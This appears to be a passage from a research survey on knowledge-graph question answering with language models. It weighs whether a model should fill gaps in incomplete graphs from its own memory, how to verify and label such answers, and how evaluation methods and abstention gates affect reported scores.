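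Real graphs are incomplete and models know many of the missing facts, so there is a case for letting models use their memory. *Generate-on-Graph* treats the model as a second knowledge graph for this reason. Some questions also need common sense that a graph may not contain. In 4% of the KG2Code errors, the model needed such knowledge to filter the candidates, for example to tell a city from a region.

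The measured effect of Canedo's instruction to use only the supplied facts depends on how the scorer reads the replies. With the less strict method, the instruction appeared to lower F1 by 0.127 when a model could answer without the graph and raise it by 0.012 when it couldn't, as we would expect if the instruction kept models from using helpful knowledge from memory. With the stricter method, it appeared to lower F1 by 0.024 in the first case and raise it by 0.090 in the second, so Canedo doesn't accept these figures as evidence for that explanation.

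Tests of incomplete graphs may also overstate how useful a model's memory would be with other graphs. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) follows the usual method of deleting needed triples at random from the graphs behind CWQ and WebQSP, at levels of 20% and 40%. The deleted facts are still public, so a model may have learned them in training, unlike the facts in a private graph.

That paper also argues against relying on memory, because a fact the model adds from memory can be correct and still be impossible to verify. An answer from the graph can be checked. When Sun and colleagues asked for the spring training stadium of the Philadelphia Phillies, their system gave an outdated name, Bright House Field. A user could follow the path to the outdated triple and correct it, which would not have been possible if the model had recalled the old name from training.

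Another option is to look for a different route through the remaining graph. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) does this and, with 40% of the needed triples missing, reports better results than Generate-on-Graph, which generates facts instead. Step-by-step prompting from memory alone scored well below Explore-over-Graph. But these comparisons are between whole systems, and *MissDiag* (2026) cautions that a lower score on an incomplete graph can reflect the missing evidence, the system's response to it, or the way the benchmark scores answers.

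To abstain, a system must recognise when the evidence is insufficient. Pham and colleagues added a gate that made their system better at this, but the gate also rejected some graphs that contained the answer. A system that falls back on memory can at least label the answers that relied on it. The chain-of-relations system already records which fallback it used and why, so it could show users which answers the graph supports and which came partly or wholly from memory.
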